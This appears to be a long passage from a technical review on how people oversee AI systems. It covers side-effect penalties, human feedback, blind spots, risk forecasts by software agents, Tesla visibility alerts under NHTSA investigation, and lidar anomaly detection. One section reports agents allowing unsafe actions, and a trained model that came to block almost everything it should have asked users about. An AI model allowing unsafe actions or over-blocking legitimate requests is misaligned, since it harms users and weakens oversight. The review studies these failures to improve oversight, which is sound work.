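In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the method in a much larger setting, the *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) benchmark. An agent in SafeLife builds or removes patterns of living cells, and a cell's survival depends on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The reward ignores green cells, but the researchers measured how much the agent disturbed them. The agent had one extra goal, taken from a network that had learned to compress the agent's view into a single number.

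The agent with the penalty caused 28, 39 and 63 per cent as many side effects as the agent without it on three tasks, and about 75 per cent as many on a fourth. It earned more reward on two tasks, about the same on one and less on one, so the penalty didn't always reduce performance. This is good evidence that using one unrelated goal can protect things the designers never mentioned. But the agent could see the green cells, and hiding them would have tested unmodelled effects more directly.

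A recent extension, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaces the *Q* values with any scoring function and adjusts λ while the system is running. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The scores could come from a source with information the planner lacks, which would help with the vase. The guarantee presumably covers only outcomes that someone detects and counts, so it would not limit scratches that go unnoticed.

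### Learning about the damage from a person

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The robot does not initially know about this damage and learns a penalty for it from human feedback, which the researchers simulated. The person can approve or reject single actions, correct the robot as it moves, or demonstrate the task. Corrections required few examples but needed constant supervision. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave the robot no information about places the demonstrator had avoided.

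In these tests the robot could tell what kind of surface it was on. When the researchers removed that information, the robot could learn the penalty only from whether it was pushing the box, and it learned much less from the feedback. Suppose a quarter of the floor is rug and the robot is penalized 10 for each push across a square of rug. It receives 10 for some pushes and 0 for others that look identical to it, so its best estimate is a penalty of 2.5 for every push. The shortest route then looks best, even if it crosses the rug. More feedback would only make the estimate of 2.5 more precise.

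Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore tried having the person change the room instead of the robot's model. The robot shares a few sample routes, and the person moves the vase or covers the rug with a protective sheet. In a simulated setting where feedback had failed, at most five routes were enough to choose a change that prevented the damage.

Here, a plan preview helps with an unmodelled side effect. The preview shows the route correctly, and the person knows that a vase is standing on it, which the system's model leaves out. But the simulated person already knew what each route would damage, while a real person would have to work that out. A real person would also need control over the surroundings, which is realistic in a home or warehouse but not on a public street. The researchers limited the method to side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous.

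### Finding an agent's blind spots

A person's feedback can also show where an agent should ask for help. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers a car trained in a simulator that has no ambulances. On a real road, the car would confidently keep driving when it should pull over, because it can't tell a street with an ambulance from one without. The paper calls a state in the agent's model a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation corresponding to that state.

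No number of acceptable actions can prove that a state isn't a blind spot, though a single unacceptable one proves that it is. Suppose a vase stands in the way in one of every 20 rooms that look identical to the robot. If a person watches the robot push a box through 20 such rooms chosen at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that nothing breaks.

Demonstrations are harder to interpret than corrections. If the person takes a different route from the agent, the agent's route may be harmful, or both may be fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used statistical methods to estimate how unreliable each kind of label was, then trained a model to predict blind spots in states the person had never commented on. In two simulated games, the model predicted blind spots better than simpler methods did and helped the agent decide when to ask for help. Corrections were informative overall, but demonstrations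 sometimes missed important errors because the demonstrator never entered the situations where the agent would have made them.

The method relies on blind spots being associated with something the agent can detect. A car with no concept of an ambulance may still detect that one is unusually large or brightly coloured. If vases usually stand near sofas and the robot can recognise sofas, it could learn to ask for help near them. It would have no such clue to a vase in the middle of an empty floor.

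### When planner and person compare models

Another approach takes into account that the person also has a model of the room. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced *model reconciliation*, in which a system explains a surprising plan by suggesting changes to the person's model. Suppose a robot takes a long route because its model correctly records a door as locked, while the person thinks the door is open. The robot explains its route by telling the person that the door is locked. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a model update after which the robot's best plan is also the best plan in the person's model. Planners usually look for the smallest such update.

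A follow-up study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), found that people understood explanations of this kind and thought they were necessary, which supports using them when the system is right. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states that the method assumes the system's model is correct and that the system has an approximate copy of the person's model. The first assumption is false in the vase example.

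If the robot's copy of the person's model did contain the vase, the robot would in effect explain the direct route by saying "there is no vase there". The person could see that this was wrong and would know what the robot's model was missing, which would be more useful than a preview of the route alone. But the robot would then already have the information it needed to question its own plan. More likely, its designers would build both models from the same list of features, and comparing them would show no difference. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later versions of the method that can handle several possible human models, but at least one of those models would have to contain the vase.

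Klassen and colleagues mention a simpler option of offering the person several different plans. Someone who knows about the vase can pick a route that avoids it, even if the model cannot represent vases. This takes more of the person's time, and it works only if one of the plans happens to avoid the damage.

### Forecasts for software agents

AI agents that use websites and apps increasingly predict the result of a click before making it. *SafePred* (2026) and *SeerGuard* (2026), for example, predict an action's effects and check the prediction for risks before the agent acts.

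Software can hide side effects completely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that when an agent calls an external tool, such as a database, this changes parts of the environment that the agent cannot observe directly. For instance, deleting a folder might also delete colleagues' copies, while the next screen shows only a shorter list of files.

Developers also have good reasons to leave details out of these forecasts. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) found that agents benefited more from knowing that a menu had opened than from an accurate picture of its icons. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that forecasts should capture only the "decision-relevant consequences" of an action, without drawing the next screen. Forecasting this way improved the agents' performance and saved time. But if "decision-relevant" means relevant to the task, the forecast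 can leave out side effects for the same reason that the robot's model leaves out the vase.

Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, measured how much such forecasts miss. In one example, an agent is about to install a software update from an unverified source. The forecast that the update will install successfully may be correct, but it omits that the source is unverified, which should stop the agent. In their test, a model receives a goal, a security policy, a web page and a proposed action. It must predict the result, list the security evidence and decide whether to go ahead, ask the user or block the action.

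People judged 86 per cent of 3,000 forecasts from ten openly available models to be plausible. Yet in the unsafe cases, the models' forecasts included only 23 to 38 per cent of the evidence that should have determined the decision. Plausibility also did not indicate safety, since the correct decision was to ask or block in 80 per cent of the cases with plausible forecasts, the same share as in all cases.

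Three commercial models did no better on a set of 300 cases:

| Model | Decisive evidence reported | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 23% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 4% |

The models ran with different settings, so the table is not a fair ranking, and newer models may do better. The evidence score depends on matching a prepared list, so it may miss warnings that a model worded differently. Still, the evidence was on the page each model was given, and each model was explicitly asked for it, so these omissions are easier to fix than a hidden change in a database.

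Training on such cases helped the models report the evidence but didn't reliably improve their decisions. One version of Llama, Meta's open model, went from reporting 23 per cent of the evidence to 88 per cent. But the share of cases in which it correctly chose to ask the user fell from 74 per cent to less than 1 per cent, because it now blocked almost everything it should have asked about. The training covered five known families of risk, so these results are weak evidence about kinds of harm nobody has listed.

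*How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) recommends asking users to confirm sensitive operations. If the confirmation message only repeats the forecast, the user reads that the update will install successfully and has no reason to refuse. A message that also copied the publisher's name and the download address directly from the page would give them something to check.

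## Warnings and uncertainty estimates from the system itself

A system could warn the reviewer when its world model may be missing something. If a car with the sun in its cameras displayed "poor visibility" beside a path it showed as clear, the driver would know to trust the path less. The warning can add information even though it comes from the same car, because it can use sensor data that never reached the car's list of detected objects.

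In the earlier notation, the display *D* depends only on the estimate *B*. Let *U* be a warning that the car computes directly from its sensor data *O*. The data processing inequality then gives

*I*(*W*; *D*, *U*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *O*)

A warning based on sensor data is limited to what the sensors recorded, but that can be much more than the world model kept. For example, a washed-out image is evidence of glare even when the detector finds nothing in it. But if a van hides a child from the sensors, a warning can only mark the ground behind the van as unseen, just as it would if no child were there.

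### Confidence, disagreement and unfamiliarity

The simplest warning is a *confidence score*, the probability that a detector attaches to each object it reports. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the detector is right, so that nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Good calibration on average can hide bad calibration in particular conditions. If a detector gives 1,000 objects a score of 0.9 and 900 of those detections are correct, the scores are calibrated overall, but the detector could be correct on 855 of 900 objects in good light and only 45 of 100 in glare.

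Confidence scores can also be high for objects the detector has never learned. In a common design, the network gives each label a raw score *s* and converts the raw scores to probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ e<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

Raw scores of 5 for "plastic bag", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist" give "plastic bag" a probability of about 98 per cent. Scores of −2, −6 and −7 give the same probability, because only the differences between them matter. An object that resembles none of the labels can therefore get a confident label if it resembles one of them slightly more than the others.

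A second method compares several copies of a network that engineers have trained from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree on situations that were common in training and to differ on rare ones. Suppose two copies estimate the chance that a shape is a pedestrian. If both answer 50 per cent, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If one answers 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but at least one copy has learned something wrong. A standard measure separates the two cases by subtracting the copies' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their average answer:

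disagreement = *H*(*p̄*) − average of *H*(*p<sub>m</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>m</sub>* is the answer from copy *m* and *p̄* is the average answer. The measure is 0 bits when both copies answer 50 per cent, and about 0.92 bits when one answers 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent.

Copies trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If five copies each independently missed a hazard 10 per cent of the time, all five would miss it once in 100,000 times. But if they miss it because their training data contained no ambulances, or because glare has hidden it from the one camera they share, all five miss it together and their disagreement is zero.

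*Unfamiliar-input detectors* measure how far a new image is from the training data. One version records the average *μ<sub>i</sub>* and the usual spread *σ<sub>i</sub>* of each number in the network's internal code, then adds up how unusual the new code *z* is:

*d*<sup>2</sup> = Σ ((*z<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>i</sub>*) / *σ<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

The car gives a warning when *d* exceeds a threshold. This can work for a dust storm or a dirty lens because they change the whole image. A small object on an ordinary street may barely change *d*, and if the object doesn't affect the network's code, *d* doesn't change at all. The parked van is an even harder case because a van at the kerb of a residential street is a very familiar scene.

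The threshold is also hard to set. A camera that takes 36 pictures a second produces about 130,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one familiar picture in a thousand gives about 130 false alarms an hour. Consecutive pictures are alike, so the false alarms would often come in bursts, but a driver would still soon ignore them.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have tested such methods on research and prototype systems, either inside the software or against prepared test data. Evidence from cars on sale concerns simpler warnings and is discouraging.

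### Tesla's poor-visibility alerts

When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. That is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*.

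NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

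The software that should warn about glare can therefore fail to notice the same glare that removes a vehicle from the world model. A completely white image should be easy to recognise. Weaker glare is probably harder to recognise, because it can hide one vehicle while most of the image still looks normal.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. On this estimate, the other six would have happened as they did. In the document that closed the earlier stage of the investigation, NHTSA also mentions Tesla's April 2025 claim that a new way of reading the camera sensors eliminates the effect of glare. If this is true, it would reduce the need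 for a glare warning, though it would not obviously help with fog or dust.

The nine crashes don't show how often the alerts fail. An alert that comes in time usually leaves no crash to investigate, so a list of crashes contains mostly failures. There may also be more than nine, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. The agency planned to examine six more recent incidents.

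NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks for figures that would help settle the matter. Its 24 requests include the confidence value that triggers each alert, and how many times the detection software was right, missed poor visibility or raised a false alarm. Another asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether this increased misses. The agency also asks for a list of the visibility conditions the system can't recognise, although Tesla can list only the ones it knows about.

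For each crash, the letter requests a recreation of what the car's screen would have shown just before and during the crash. These recreations could reveal whether the screen showed drivers an open lane when there was a vehicle ahead. The agency writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle, or that they had to intervene.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that on 6 August the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about alert thresholds and the recreated screens. The original deadline of 12 August still applied to the others, including the request for counts of misses and false alarms.

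### A lane indicator that often stays silent

Yang and colleagues studied a simpler warning on a much larger sample of driving. Lane-keeping assistance steers a car back towards the middle of its lane, and a dashboard symbol shows whether the system currently detects the lane markings. In the United States, 86 per cent of 2023 model-year cars had the feature. The researchers analysed 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda models, from a collection of recordings in which lane keeping was difficult.

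Nobody can say for certain whether the markings were detectable in each second, so the researchers compared three imperfect signals:

- the status on the car's own display
- the confidence of a separate camera system, openpilot, mounted on the windscreen
- whether the driver steered unusually hard within the next three seconds

They combined these in a *latent-class model*, a method from medicine for judging several diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. The model assumes that each second is either good or degraded, and works out how reliable each signal must be to produce the observed pattern of agreement. Let *π* be the share of degraded seconds. Each signal has a *sensitivity* *Se*, the chance that it reports a problem in a degraded second, and a *specificity* *Sp*, the chance that it reports none in a good one. The display and the separate camera should then both report a problem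 in this share of seconds:

*π* *Se*<sub>1</sub> *Se*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *π*)(1 − *Sp*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *Sp*<sub>2</sub>)

With the study's estimates, this is 0.13 × 0.47 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.16 × 0.01, or about 5.0 per cent. The recordings contain 1,818 such seconds out of 37,353, or 4.9 per cent.

The display reported fewer than half of the degraded seconds (sensitivity 0.47). Estimated sensitivity was 0.46 for Toyota, 0.44 for Hyundai and 0.79 for Honda. A reading of "detected" lowered the chance that the second was degraded only from 13 per cent to 8 per cent. In half of the episodes in which the separate camera's confidence stayed low for two seconds or more, the display never reported a problem. In the other half, it usually reported one at once. Faster alerts would therefore help little, because the usual failure was to give no alert.

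The method assumes that the signals err independently, so that in a degraded second a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely. That is doubtful for two cameras facing the same road. Three yes-or-no signals have eight possible combinations, whose shares must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model needs all seven to estimate its unknowns (*π* and two rates for each signal), leaving none to estimate a correlation. The researchers instead assumed correlations between the display and the separate camera of 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the largest possible value. The display's estimated sensitivity was 0.42, 0.39 and 0.45 respectively, so allowing for shared errors would not make it look better.

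They didn't run the same test on the driver's steering, which is probably not independent of the separate camera either. Drivers steer hard in bends, where the camera's confidence also tended to fall, so some of the seconds the model labels "degraded" may be sharp bends. A direct count that ignores the steering still gives almost the same answer. The display reported a problem in 45 per cent of the seconds when the camera's confidence was low.

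It is less certain that the displays were wrong to report no problem. Low confidence in openpilot doesn't prove that Toyota's camera had lost the lane, and if Toyota's system was still following the markings, its display was correct. Oddly, though, Toyota's display reported a problem less often on faded markings (21 per cent of the time) than on clear ones (31 per cent). The vehicle model alone also predicted the display's status nearly as well as the model combined with the markings, light, traffic and speed. This suggests that much of the difference between displays comes from how each manufacturer decides when to report a problem, although the makes were also driven on different roads.

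The study probably also misses some confident errors. If both camera systems mistook a line of tar for a lane marking, neither would report a problem, and the model would most likely count that second as good.

In 78 per cent of the silent seconds, the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn. In the rest, about 48 seconds per hour of driving, the car was apparently steering itself. In 46 per cent of those cases, it moved sideways by more than 50 centimetres over the next three seconds, compared with 6 per cent when the display and the camera agreed that the lane was visible. Some of this movement may be measurement error, because the car's position came from the same camera system whose confidence was low. Yang and colleagues reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, but this doesn't rule out measurement error, because the camera's confidence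 was by definition low in those silent seconds too.

### Showing uncertainty to drivers

Even an accurate warning helps only if drivers respond to it well. Colley and colleagues summarise experiments that had mixed results. Helldin and colleagues displayed the car's uncertainty as abstract bars, and drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less. Beller and colleagues used a simple symbol with human features, which increased drivers' trust and their awareness of the situation.

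These results don't necessarily conflict, because trust can rise or fall on average over a whole drive, depending on how often the car was uncertain. Taking control sooner is more direct evidence of a benefit, provided the driver needed to take over.

Kunze and colleagues, who displayed uncertainty over the road scene instead of on the dashboard, found that hue was particularly effective at conveying urgency. That finding is relevant to Tesla's 2024 decision to change its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore alarms that are often false, but a driver watching the road can easily miss a yellow message with no chime.

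Colley's group also points out that an abstract symbol can obscure where the uncertainty comes from. A driver who sees a bar fall to 40 per cent doesn't know whether to look at the parked van, the oncoming cyclist or the lane markings. Colouring part of the scene would show them, but the software has to identify which part to colour. It can do this for a cyclist it has detected with low confidence or for ground hidden behind a van, but not for a pedestrian whom the detector has confidently classified as background.

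### Marking the uncertain parts of a predicted video

If the world model generates video, a consequence preview can show more precisely where the prediction is uncertain. For example, the system can generate several futures from the same starting image and colour the places where they differ. This shows possibilities that a single sharp video leaves out, such as the several positions the opponent in *Boxing* might have moved to.

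The number of generated futures limits which risks a colour-coded preview can show. Suppose the model gives a 1 per cent chance that a pedestrian will step out at a certain spot. If the system generates ten futures, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) that none will show her stepping out, and the preview will leave the spot uncoloured. With 300 futures, that chance falls to about 5 per cent, but generating them takes far more computing. If the model cannot represent people stepping out from behind vans, she will not appear in any of the futures, however many the system generates.

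Another way is to train the model to predict its own error in each part of the picture by comparing its past forecasts with what the cameras later recorded. The model could learn, for example, that its forecasts are often wrong at the edge of a parked vehicle, where the car's movement reveals ground that was hidden. It would then mark the area behind the van as doubtful without predicting a child. But these error estimates also come from training data, so they can be too low in situations the data didn't cover, which is where a reviewer most needs them.

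Models that predict features instead of images can compare several predictors in the same way. If the encoder has dropped the pedestrian from its features, all the predictors can agree perfectly on a prediction that leaves her out.

Planners can also use these estimates to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each plan's score. This steers the car away from plans that depend on uncertain predictions and makes it harder for the planner to exploit errors in the model. However, the plan that reaches the reviewer has then already been screened for uncertainty, so most of the remaining dangerous plans would appear with no warning colour.

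### Which missing hazards a warning can reach

How much a warning can help depends on where the system lost the hazard:

| How the system loses the hazard | What could trigger a warning | When there would be no useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| The van hides the child | The car can't see the ground behind the van | The marker is the same at every parked van, so drivers ignore it |
| The camera records her, but the detector outputs nothing | Glare, fog, an unfamiliar image, or a copy of the detector that does find her | The image looks clear and ordinary, and every copy misses her |
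| The detector labels her as a plastic bag | A low score, or copies that choose different labels | Every copy confidently chooses "plastic bag" |
| The system predicts that she will wait at the kerb | Predicted paths that differ | Every predicted path stays on the kerb |

Warnings are therefore most useful for scene-wide conditions that engineers know about, such as glare, fog and blocked views, and least useful when the model misses a single hazard in a familiar scene.

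A partial warning can also make drivers less careful when it is off. Suppose 100,000 of a million paths are in glare, 1 per cent of paths contain a hazard whether or not there is glare, and the system misses half the hazards in glare and 1 per cent of the rest. It then misses 500 hazards in glare and 90 in good light. A driver who finds 80 per cent of these by watching the road still misses 118 of the 590.

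If a glare warning comes on in 47 per cent of the cases where it should, the same rate as the lane indicators, and never in good light, it covers 235 of the missed hazards and leaves 355 without a warning. If drivers find 95 per cent of the hazards when warned and still find 80 per cent when not, they fail to find 83 instead of 118. But if they relax when there is no warning and find fewer than 70 per cent of those hazards, they do worse than they did without the glare warning. A drop of that size is plausible, since students with an aid in Skitka's flight simulator missed far more of the events it did not announce than students without one.

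The car itself can act on the warning, which avoids some of this problem. If it slows down when its cameras are impaired, the driver has more time to find a hazard and any collision is less severe, even if the driver misses the message on the screen. In its July letter, NHTSA asks whether Tesla's cars brake, slow or steer before they hand control back to the driver in poor visibility.

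## Raw sensor feeds beside the rendered scene

A *raw feed* is sensor output, such as camera video or laser points, that reaches the screen before software has turned it into objects. If a car's detector misses a child standing at the kerb, the rendered scene shows an empty kerb, but the video still shows the child. The sensor data *O* now reaches the reviewer by two routes, and the feed *F* does not pass through the world model *B*:

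*O* → *B* → *D*

*O* → *F*

Together, the display and the feed can reveal no more about the street than the sensors recorded. Warnings computed from sensor data have the same limit, but a warning reduces an image to a short message, while a feed keeps the detail and lets the reviewer spot hazards that the software missed or mislabelled. The feed still cannot show the child behind the parked van, because the van blocks the camera's view too.

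### Finding the mismatch in time

To check the preview against the feed, a reviewer has to find an object in the video, look for it in the rendered scene, and, if it is missing, judge whether that matters. The last step is hard because designers deliberately leave out some harmless objects.

Suppose each of the three steps takes one second, and the reviewer needs another second to start braking. At 30 mph the car covers 176 feet in those four seconds and about 40 more while braking hard, so the comparison is too slow for anything that comes into view less than about 220 feet ahead.

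A reviewer gets more warning on a motorway if the sensors reach far enough. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a self-driving truck that travels at 65 mph with a lidar range of more than 450 metres, or about 15 seconds of driving. If the truck needs 105 metres to stop, a reviewer has nearly 12 seconds to spot an error before it must brake. But an object that far away may be only a few dots on a screen, and the reviewer doesn't know in advance which object is missing from the rendered scene. Checking 20 road users at two seconds each would take 40 seconds.

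Someone who sees a child in front of a moving car should brake without first checking whether the rendered scene shows the child. Comparing the raw sensor feed with the rendered scene is more useful when the vehicle is stopped and waiting for a remote operator's approval, or when an engineer is replaying a recording.

### Where people can see sensor data

Waymo's passenger screen draws pedestrians and cyclists from the lidar's laser points. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Ryan Powell, who led Waymo's design research, explains that riders liked seeing arms and legs move, and that a wheelchair or crutches also show up. An earlier version drew other vehicles the same way, but lidar only measures the sides facing it, so they looked "half-rendered". The team worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, so Waymo replaced the vehicles' laser points with flat blue rectangles.

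The half-drawn vehicles showed more accurately what the lidar had measured. The points that depict pedestrians may also be less raw than they look. The screen underlines pedestrians in white and cyclists in blue, so the software has probably identified them before drawing their points. If so, a pedestrian it failed to detect would be missing from the screen, even though every dot on the screen is a real measurement.

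WardsAuto describes an early Waymo screen that occasionally showed the live lidar map, which is closer to a raw feed. But passengers have little reason to study it. Waymo (2019) tells riders that it asks for their attention only when absolutely necessary, which makes sense because they may be answering email and cannot steer.

Engineers get a view better suited to finding errors. *Aurora's robust perception system*, from Future Transport-News, shows a San Francisco street with coloured boxes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians laid over the raw lidar data. An undetected pedestrian would appear there as a cluster of points with no box. An engineer replaying a crash can pause on that frame as long as needed, as Cruise's investigators could with the camera footage of the trapped woman's feet.

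### Experiments with video, laser points and boxes

Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people drive a car-sized vehicle by remote control around a 40-metre obstacle course. Each person drove it once with camera video, once with laser points, and once with both. The table gives the averages:

| View | Workload (0 to 100) | Lap time | Collisions | Distance from stop line |
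|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 42.7 | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm |
| Laser points | 48.0 | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm |
| Both | 34.6 | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm |

Drivers found the combined view easiest to use. However, its workload and lap time results were significantly better only than those for laser points alone, and the number of collisions did not differ significantly between any of the views. The paper's conclusion that the combined view "maximizes safety margins" is therefore stronger than its data support.

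The laser view was not completely raw either. To avoid overloading the drivers, software removed points at ground level, using a height threshold of 20 centimetres. A filter like that could remove a brick or a plank along with the road.

Older results are less favourable to combined views. Kuczma and colleagues cite an early experiment by Keskinpala and Adams, in which adding depth data to video seemed to increase workload and worsen performance. They also cite a study by Boker and Lanir in which a view from above sometimes made important features harder to spot.

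In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) tested boxes drawn over video. Their 37 participants acted as remote assistants for a simulated shuttle that had stopped at a busy junction, and pressed a button when they thought it could safely turn left. The boxes reduced collisions and workload and largely made up for thick fog. People took longer to decide, but that delay seems acceptable for a stationary shuttle.

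In the fog, the boxes supplied information missing from the video, which is the reverse of using the video to catch errors in the boxes. Schrank and colleagues did not vary how many road users the boxes missed. Neither experiment measured the detection rate a designer would need, which is how often people notice something in the video that is missing from the rendered scene.

Breast screening is the closest comparison, because readers see the X-ray itself, the equivalent of a raw feed, beside the software's marks. In a study by Taib and colleagues, readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they worked without it. People who have the software's answer may therefore overlook a hazard that the raw feed shows.

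### Making every laser return answer for itself

Software can make the comparison much faster than a person. It takes every laser return from the space the vehicle is about to drive through and removes those that come from the ground or from an object already on the system's object list. If enough returns remain, something unexplained is in the way and the vehicle should slow down or stop.

Aurora (2021) calls its version of this rule "No Measurement Left Behind". Its software also filters out known nuisances such as exhaust fumes and sensor artefacts, then labels whatever remains as generic objects and tracks any that move. In one recording, a box falls out of a pickup truck. The software can't identify the box but immediately covers it with small grey blocks, and the vehicle stops.

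By 2026 Aurora had a component called the Remainder Explainer, which scores how important it is to avoid each leftover object. The score depends on the object's size, movement and probable material, so the truck can run over a tumbleweed instead of braking hard on a motorway. Near El Paso, the component detected a charred trailer partly blocking the lane, something absent from its training data, and the truck drove around it.

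A score like this is probably unavoidable, because a truck that stopped for every plastic bag would also be dangerous. But it makes misclassification possible again, since software that underestimates an object's hardness could decide to drive over it. Aurora describes successes but does not report how often the component misses a hazard or stops unnecessarily.

A return can also get the wrong explanation. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show a standard network labelling an armchair on a road as "road". A check that trusted this label would dismiss the armchair as ground. Using measured height instead would catch the armchair but might miss something flatter. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) warn that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many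 smaller objects.

### Obstacles without names

An occupancy grid, like the one Autoware gives its planner, avoids labels altogether. It divides the area around the vehicle into small cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something solid. When a laser pulse bounces back, the software raises that probability for the cell where the pulse hit and lowers it for the cells the pulse passed through. Cells behind the hit keep their old value. The update is easiest to write in odds:

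new odds = old odds × *P*(reading | occupied) / *P*(reading | free)

Suppose each hit multiplies the odds that a grid cell is occupied by 4, and each beam that passes through the cell halves them. A cell starts at even odds because nothing is known about it. Two hits raise the odds to 16 to 1, or a 94 per cent chance that the cell is occupied, so the planner can reject any path through it. An armchair blocks the path just as a car would. The ground behind a parked van stays at even odds, which is how the grid records a blind spot.

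Small and sudden obstacles are harder to represent. If one pulse hits a thin post and three others pass through the same cell, the odds that the cell is occupied fall to 1 to 2, and the post seems more likely to be absent than present. If ten pulses have passed through an empty cell before a child steps into it, the odds stand at 1 to 1,024, and it takes five hits to bring them back to even. Designers can reduce this delay by capping the odds or letting old readings fade.

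*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a remote driving system that showed the operator video and an occupancy grid made from laser data. This display does not depend on a detector recognising anything.

### How well software spots the unexpected

Researchers test a related skill with road-anomaly benchmarks, in which software must pick out objects that were not in its training data. One of the best known, SegmentMeIfYouCan, has a track of web photographs with anomalies and a track of staged obstacles on roads. The usual score is *average precision*, which reaches 100 if the software ranks every anomalous pixel above every normal one.

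*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists results for both tracks. A method from 2022 scored 49.1 on anomalies and 5.0 on obstacles. The best scores are now 96.6 and 95.3, from two different methods, so the benchmark is close to solved on this measure.

Pixel scores favour large objects, however, because a cow covers far more pixels than a brick. Mask2Anomaly, one of the methods in that list, scores 93.3 on the obstacle track when measured by pixels. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a score of 69.8 for Mask2Anomaly on the same track, using a measure that counts whole objects, both missed and falsely reported. Mu and colleagues add that most methods look for unfamiliar textures, so they can overlook a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane.

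The STU benchmark by Nekrasov and colleagues does the same for lidar, where progress has been even faster. The best of its original methods had an average precision of 6.9 in 2025. Jiang, Cao and colleagues reached 90.0 in November 2026 with the method in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*. Part of their system learns to reconstruct the features of ordinary scenes and flags points that it reconstructs badly, which is a learned test of whether a return has an explanation.

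False alarms fell just as sharply. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) count 194 million laser points in the 1,960 test scans. When their method catches 95 per cent of the anomalous points, it also flags 20.55 million normal ones, or about 10,500 per scan. Jiang and colleagues' method flags 0.08 per cent of normal points, or about 80 per scan.

That is still too many for a rule that stops the vehicle at a single suspicious point, so software has to group points into objects first. After grouping, Jiang and colleagues' software correctly outlined 66 per cent of the real objects, and it may have flagged parts of the others. It also reported 331 false objects, about one for every six scans. At that rate, a lidar that scans ten times a second would produce more than one false object a second, though many would be outside the vehicle's path. Waiting for an object to appear in five scans in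 a row would remove some of them but delay the response by half a second, during which a vehicle moving at 30 mph travels 22 feet.

These results come from the benchmark's public validation set and may overstate the method's performance. Li and colleagues' approach scores 74.2 there but 61.3 on the closed test set. The benchmark also leaves out objects with only a few laser points and objects more than 50 metres away, a distance a truck at 65 mph covers in 1.7 seconds.

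A high benchmark score would not guarantee that an anomaly detector finds a missed pedestrian either. These benchmarks count pedestrians as normal, so a good anomaly detector should give a child a low anomaly score even if the object detector has missed her. Checking for unexplained returns covers this case because it tests whether the returns belong to an object the car has listed.

### When the feed fails too

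Glare that hides an object from a camera also hides it from anyone watching that camera's video. Miller describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Tesla's vision system failed to detect the side of a white trailer against a bright sky. A person watching the same video might also have struggled to see the trailer. Lidar points would be a better feed in such cases because lidar supplies its own light.

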